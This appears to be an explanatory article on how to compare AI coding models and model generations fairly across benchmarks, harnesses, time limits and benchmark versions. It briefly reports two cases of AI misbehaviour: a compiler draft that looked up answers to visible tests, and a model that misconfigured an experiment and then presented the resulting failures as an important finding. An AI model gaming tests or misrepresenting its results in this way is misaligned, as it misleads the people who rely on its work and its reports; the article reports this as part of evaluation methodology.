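Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing the intended job. That description clearly fits one draft, a supposed compiler of 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But a program with ordinary bugs and no cheating would also show a gap. If each feature works 95 percent of the time, and a visible test needs one feature while a hidden test needs three, the program passes about 95 percent of the visible tests and 86 percent of the hidden ones. The gap is therefore a good measure of how much the visible score overstates a draft's quality, but it doesn't reliably indicate cheating.

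Letting an agent work longer on the visible tests did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several setups the gap grew. Zhao and colleagues also tried three ways of searching for a better draft. With Claude Code as the agent, the visible scores were nearly identical under all three, and the hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower. With Codex, always keeping the draft with the best visible score gave the largest gap, but with OpenCode it did better than a more elaborate search. None of the three methods reliably finds the draft that will work best in use.

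### The order depends on the time limit

A benchmark score applies to one time limit, and a different model can win at another. Cole and colleagues ran six models on OWE-Bench at time limits from 1/128 to 1/2 of the full limit, with four attempts per task, and compared the results with those at the full limit.

GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to one eighth of the normal one. The two were level at a quarter of the normal limit, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. For a task with the median limit of eight hours, Astra was better with an hour or less, the models were about equal with two hours, and Fable was better with eight.

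Astra's lead at short limits is unlikely to be luck. With a sixteenth of the time or less, Fable beat it on at most 4 of the 26 tasks. If the models were equally likely to win each task, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about once in 1,900 tries.

The two GPT models in the test worked until the time limit, and each doubling of the limit added roughly 5 points to their scores. Fable stopped on its own after 82 to 88 percent of the allowed time at every limit. For the two Claude models, a doubling added about 2 points at the shortest limits but about 10 at the longest. Claude Opus 5.5 scored below both GPT models at every limit except the full one, where it caught up.

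A team that needs a program within an hour should therefore compare the models with a one-hour limit, because the one of these two that ranks higher on OWE-Bench's main leaderboard does worse under that limit.

### Averages over benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. Lee breaks it down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall ECI, helped by a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it trails by 164 to 167, so a software team that went by the overall index would choose the model that scores lower on software engineering.

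Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the first results, from October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They judged the models' work by the criteria they would apply to an employee's, and the score is the share of criteria met. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and Astra both averaged 65 percent.

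This average can mislead readers about how much of the work the models can take over. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected each of these results or sent it back for revision. The criteria a model meets may also be the easy ones. In one research task, Astra set the token limit for a pilot experiment so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

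The average also excludes a simple chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep dropping tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay flat while models take over more of the work.

The next versions of the two models were much further apart. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the ECI. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees. The tasks come from a single organization, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other workplaces. Hong's results and the ECI may differ because many benchmarks contain only work that is easy to grade.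 In the October test, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that required judgment.

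## Comparing generations of a model fairly

When a new generation of a model comes out, people usually compare its score with the one its predecessor got months earlier. The harness, the reasoning settings, the provider's servers and the benchmark may have changed since then. Each of these changes can raise or lower the score, so the difference between the two scores may not be due to the model alone.

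Repeating the runs doesn't solve this problem. A measured gain has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + bias + chance error

More runs reduce only the chance error. In the constructed example, generation 2 is truly 4 points better than generation 1. If an evaluator tests generation 2 in a newer harness that adds 5 points to any model's score, the measured gain centers on 9 points. With five runs of each generation, a typical 95 percent interval is 9 ± 15, which is wide but includes the true gain. With 100 runs of each, it is 9 ± 3, which excludes the true gain. Over many repetitions of this experiment, the five-run interval would contain the true gain nearly 90 percent of the time, but the 100-run interval only about 6 percent of the time.

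### AutoLab's four families

AutoLab, which Xu and colleagues published in June 2026, holds more constant than most comparisons. Each task starts with a program that works but is deliberately far from optimal, and the model has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. The tasks cover system optimization (such as faster sorting or encryption), puzzles, developing AI models, and CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's graphics chips. On the speed tasks, the score is

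score = ½ × log(starting time / new time) / log(starting time / reference time)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those values. A human expert's reference program earns 0.5. In one task, the starting program takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds, for a score of about 0.93.

Xu and colleagues ran 17 models three times on every task, always in the Terminus 2 harness. The models include an older and a newer generation from each of four families. The table gives their mean scores.

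| Family | All 36 tasks | System optimization (15) | Puzzles (10) | Model development (7) | CUDA (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 → K2.6 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.42 | 0.28 → 0.25 |
| MiMo V2 Pro → V2.5 Pro | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.35 → 0.47 | 0.27 → 0.18 |
| MiniMax M2.5 → M2.7 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.27 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.42 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
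| Qwen 3.5 Plus → 3.6 Plus | 0.37 → 0.27 | 0.39 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.26 | 0.42 → 0.39 | 0.25 → 0.00 |

Xu and colleagues give no intervals for these changes, but their stability analysis allows rough estimates. For each newer model, they report the run-to-run standard deviation on a task, averaged over tasks, which is 0.189 for Kimi K2.6, 0.158 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 0.152 for the other two. If the older generations varied as much, the standard error of each change due to run-to-run variation is the newer model's standard deviation times √(2/3), divided by √36.

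| Family | Change | Standard error from runs | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | +0.06 | 0.026 | 2.3 |
| MiMo | +0.08 | 0.021 | 3.9 |
| MiniMax | +0.03 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| Qwen | −0.10 | 0.022 | 4.7 |

The real standard errors are probably somewhat larger, because averaging standard deviations from three runs understates the noise. On these 36 tasks, the data support MiMo's gain and Qwen's decline. Kimi's gain is borderline, and MiniMax's could easily be luck.

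The evidence that these changes would hold on other tasks of the same kind is weaker. Xu and colleagues publish task-by-task scores only for the newer models. The difference in score between two of these, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, has a standard deviation of 0.24 across tasks. If the change from one generation to the next varies as much, each change in the table has a standard error of 0.04. Qwen's decline is then 2.5 standard errors and MiMo's gain is 2, and neither would remain significant after Holm's correction for four model families.

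Kimi's overall gain comes entirely from system optimization. The increase of 0.15 on those 15 tasks adds 0.06 to the average over all 36, and the changes in the other three categories nearly cancel out. The system optimization increase is 3.8 times its standard error from run-to-run variation, so it is much better established than the overall gain. The declines in model development (seven tasks) and CUDA (four tasks) are each smaller than one standard error, so they are not evidence that K2.6 got worse in either category.

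The gain in system optimization from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 may come from a faster server rather than the new model. Xu and colleagues reached K2.5 through Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and K2.6 through Cloudflare, but used the same provider for both generations of the other three families. Because AutoLab limits time, a faster server lets a model try more improvements. More runs through the same two providers would not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the server.

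Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The stability analysis lists a mean of 0.52 for Kimi K2.6 instead of 0.46, so the standard deviations in that analysis may describe a different set of runs or tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus's score for model development is 0.88 in the discussion of generations but 0.39 in the main results table.

### The same tasks in another study

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models on the same 36 tasks, again three times each. The researchers used Claude Code as the harness and told the models to keep a record of their experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739, compared with 0.68 for Opus 4.6 in AutoLab, which looks like a gain of 0.06.

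Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested in both studies, rose from 0.50 to 0.652. If the change of setup can raise the same model's score by 0.15, Opus's gain of 0.06 is no evidence that the new generation is better. Subtracting 0.15 from Opus's new score wouldn't correct the comparison, because the new setup may help some models more than others.

### When the gain depends on the harness

When the effect of changing the model depends on the harness, statisticians call it an *interaction*. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured one in their flight-delay study by replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 in three harnesses. The two models are different sizes from the same family, not successive generations, but the same calculation applies.

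| Harness | GLM-5.3 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7513 | 0.0152 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7446 | 0.0067 |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7455 | 0.0055 |

Upgrading to the larger model raised pi's average by more than twice as much as OpenCode's or Hermes's. Pi went from the lowest average of the three with the smaller model to the highest with the larger one. Its gain exceeded OpenCode's by 3.3 standard errors and Hermes's by 2.7, and both differences remained significant after Holm's correction. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka still call the result exploratory, because they chose to compare the gains after seeing the data. On flights from the following year, pi's gain was no longer significantly larger than the others'.

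Detecting an interaction takes more runs than detecting a gain of the same size. An interaction is the difference between two gains, so it involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance. The rule for the number of runs becomes 32 σ² / interaction² for each of the four configurations. For the difference of 0.0097 between pi and OpenCode, that is about 37 runs per configuration. An interaction half as large as a gain takes eight times as many runs per configuration to detect as the gain itself.

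AutoLab contains a much larger interaction between model and harness. Xu and colleagues tried four models on 25 of the tasks in two more harnesses, pi and mini-SWE-agent. They added an instruction to mini-SWE-agent to keep optimizing instead of submitting the first version that works.

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Terminus 2 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| mini-SWE-agent, modified | 0.37 | 0.64 |

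GPT-5.4 is far ahead in pi and far behind in the modified mini-SWE-agent, partly because the harness affects how long a model works. Runs of Kimi K2.6 cost an average of $0.40 in pi and $2.05 in mini-SWE-agent. If two generations of one family differed in the same way, an evaluator could find a large improvement or a large decline, depending on the harness.

### One shared harness or each model's own

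Many evaluators use one harness for every model, so that differences in the software around the models can't explain differences in their scores. Epoch AI says a standard harness is usually enough to compare models. It warns that customizing the harness for each model makes models hard to compare directly and risks tuning the harness to the benchmark.

Others prefer to test each model in the product its maker offers, because that is what many customers use. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the best that current AI can do. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent, so a standard harness can considerably understate what a model can do.

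A shared harness can also favor some models over others. Li and colleagues ran every model in Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic, the developer of Opus 4.7. When they ran the other companies' models in those companies' own harnesses, the mean rose by 0.019 for GPT-5.5 and by 0.055 for Kimi K2.7 Code. Opus 4.7, which was already in its own harness, remained first by a smaller margin.

A model doesn't always score higher in its maker's own harness. In Zero2Repo, Claude Opus 5.5 solved three fewer of the 17 projects in Claude Code than in OpenCode, while GPT-6 Sol solved three more in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenCode. But Zero2Repo made only one run per project, so chance could explain differences this small. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved four projects only in Codex and one only in OpenCode. If each of those five projects were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven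 would occur 38 percent of the time.

Showing that the model itself has improved requires testing both generations in the same harness, and preferably in several. But a team deciding whether to upgrade should compare its current configuration with the one it would switch to, even if both the model and the harness change.

Testing the old model in the new harness as well shows how much each change contributes:

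total change = (old model in new harness − old model in old harness) + (new model in new harness − old model in new harness)

When a new model is tested in a new harness, the effects of the model and the harness can't be separated unless the old model is also run in the new harness. The difference between the old model's scores in the two harnesses shows the effect of the harness on that model, and the difference between the two models' scores in the new harness shows the effect of the new model there. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), for example, reports results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Terminus 2, but for GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex, so the step from 5.3 to 5.4 changes both the harness and the model.

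### Effort, servers and machines

Two generations of a model may do different amounts of work at the same reasoning setting. FrontierSWE runs every model at its maximum effort, but a new generation may have a higher maximum or use more tokens at the same setting. DeepSWE's leaderboard avoids mixing settings by listing a model once for each effort level, as Epoch AI explains. This lets readers compare two generations at similar cost as well as at their best.

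Models given the same time limit don't necessarily do the same amount of work. On OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 used 65 percent of the allowed time on average and cost $88 per run, while Fable 5.2 used 86 percent and cost $105. For a customer with a fixed deadline, a model that makes better use of the time is better. But the comparison doesn't show how much better Fable 5.2 would be if runs of both models cost the same.

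Testing a new model soon after its release can favor the older generation. When Epoch AI tested open models through different providers, it found that the providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Providers tend to fix such faults over time, so a model tested in the week of its release may score below its real ability. The format of the requests can also affect scores. MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with MiniMax's own interface than with the standard one.

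A faster computer can also raise scores, especially on tasks that reward speed. In AutoLab's 750-millisecond task, a program that matches the reference scores 0.50. If a later evaluation used a machine 20 percent faster but kept the original reference time, the same program would score about 0.55. That increase is nearly as large as Kimi's gain from one generation to the next.

### New versions of a benchmark

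FrontierSWE had 17 tasks in its first version, according to Yang and colleagues, and has 34 in its second. If the second version had kept all the old tasks and added 17 harder ones, a model that averaged 40 percent on the old tasks and 24 percent on the new ones would drop from 40 to 32 percent without having changed. An evaluator therefore can't compare an old generation's score on version 1 with a new generation's score on version 2. The evaluator has to run the old generation on version 2, or compare both generations on tasks that are the same in each version, under the same conditions.

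Removing tasks from a benchmark can make the gap between generations look smaller or larger. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench dropped tasks that every model in the latest generation of every family solved five times out of five. Suppose a new generation solves 80 of 100 tasks and the old one solves 50, and the benchmark drops 40 tasks that the new generation always solves. If the old generation solved 20 of the dropped tasks, the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 17. If it solved all 40, the gap grows to 50. Terminal-Bench now changes the first part of its version number whenever evaluators have to rerun their models.

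Scores reported under the same benchmark name sometimes cover different tasks. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and later models on all 500, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solves 342 of the 489 scores about 70 percent, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 68.4 to 70.6 percent, depending on how many of the other 11 it solves.

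### Tasks that a model may have seen in training

A newer model's training data is usually more recent, so it is more likely to include a benchmark's published solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after an audit estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Vrdoljak and colleagues tried to avoid contamination in ExpertCrowd-SWE by having engineers write tasks with no published solutions and keeping most of the tasks private.

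Exposure to test projects during training biases the comparison only if it helps one generation more than the other. The first 11 projects in Zero2Repo are so well known that models of any recent generation have probably seen them, which may raise every score without favoring the newest model. The risk of bias is greater for projects published between the two generations' training cutoffs, which only the newer generation could have seen. An evaluator can check for this bias by testing whether the gain is larger on those projects than on private tasks of similar difficulty.

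### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Many benchmark makers discard tasks that current models already solve, which can put those models at a disadvantage. Suppose an old and a new generation each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, and both solve 45 of the same tasks. A benchmark maker who discards every task the old generation solves keeps 40. On those, the old generation scores zero and the new one solves 15, or 38 percent, although the two score the same on the full set.

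Real filters are less extreme, and some of the disadvantage disappears when the old generation runs again, because it will do better on any tasks it failed by bad luck. But the filter also keeps tasks that the old generation is unusually bad at, and that disadvantage remains in every later run.

For OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues used four filter models from two companies: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. This keeps the tasks from reflecting only one model's weaknesses. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) describes a similar approach that used three filter models from different companies and selected whole groups of tasks by the models' average score, so one model's failure on a single task had little influence.

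Using several filter models makes the ranking of those models fairer, but it doesn't make it fair to compare them with a later generation. On OWE-Bench, Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 points and Fable 5.2, which was not a filter model, scored 54.6. Even if the two scores were independent, the choice of tasks would give the gain of 25.5 points an uncertainty of only about ±10, so the gain is too large to be luck. The filter may have inflated the gain but probably doesn't explain most of it, since the other three filter models faced the same filter and scored 41 to 44 points.

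To compare two generations of a model fairly, benchmark makers can filter tasks with both generations or with neither. AutoLab did not select tasks for their difficulty, so its comparisons of generations avoid the bias that comes from filtering with only one.

### A procedure for comparing two generations

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by planning the comparison as an experiment:

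1. Choose the main comparison before the first run. Write down the two configurations, the score, the number of runs, the smallest gain that matters, and how to count failures and broken rules. AutoLab's four families, each with an overall score and four category scores, offer 20 changes to choose from, and one of them is likely to look impressive by chance.
2. Freeze everything except the model. Use the same harness version, prompt, tools, time limit, task versions and scoring, and the same provider if it serves both generations. Record the reasoning effort, tokens and cost, because equal settings may not mean equal work.
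3. Run the old generation again beside the new one, instead of using its published score.
4. Interleave the runs. For example, start one run of each generation at the same time, then another pair, and so on. Suppose a provider's service gets worse in a way that costs half a point per day. If an evaluator runs generation 1 for five days and then generation 2 for five days, generation 2 loses 2.5 points, more than half of its true 4-point lead. With interleaved runs, both generations lose the same amount.
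5. Assign runs to machines at random, or give every machine the same number of runs of each generation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran every configuration on every machine within each study. But they ran GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash on different machines of the same type, so the comparison between the two models relied on the machines being equivalent.
6. Hide the generation from the graders. Remove model names from comments and file histories, shuffle the drafts, and have the same people or the same version of an AI judge grade both generations. Automatic tests don't need this step.
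7. Publish every run, including failures and rejected drafts, with its date, provider, machine, settings and cost. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published their data, code and every delivered program. They also marked which results they had planned and which they had found later.

If the old generation is no longer available, the evaluator can rerun other models from the original test that still are. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, took part in the original test of AutoLab's tasks. If the other models' scores have changed, the old generation's score is out of date too. If they haven't, a comparison with the old score is more credible, though the new setup might still have suited the missing model better or worse than the others.
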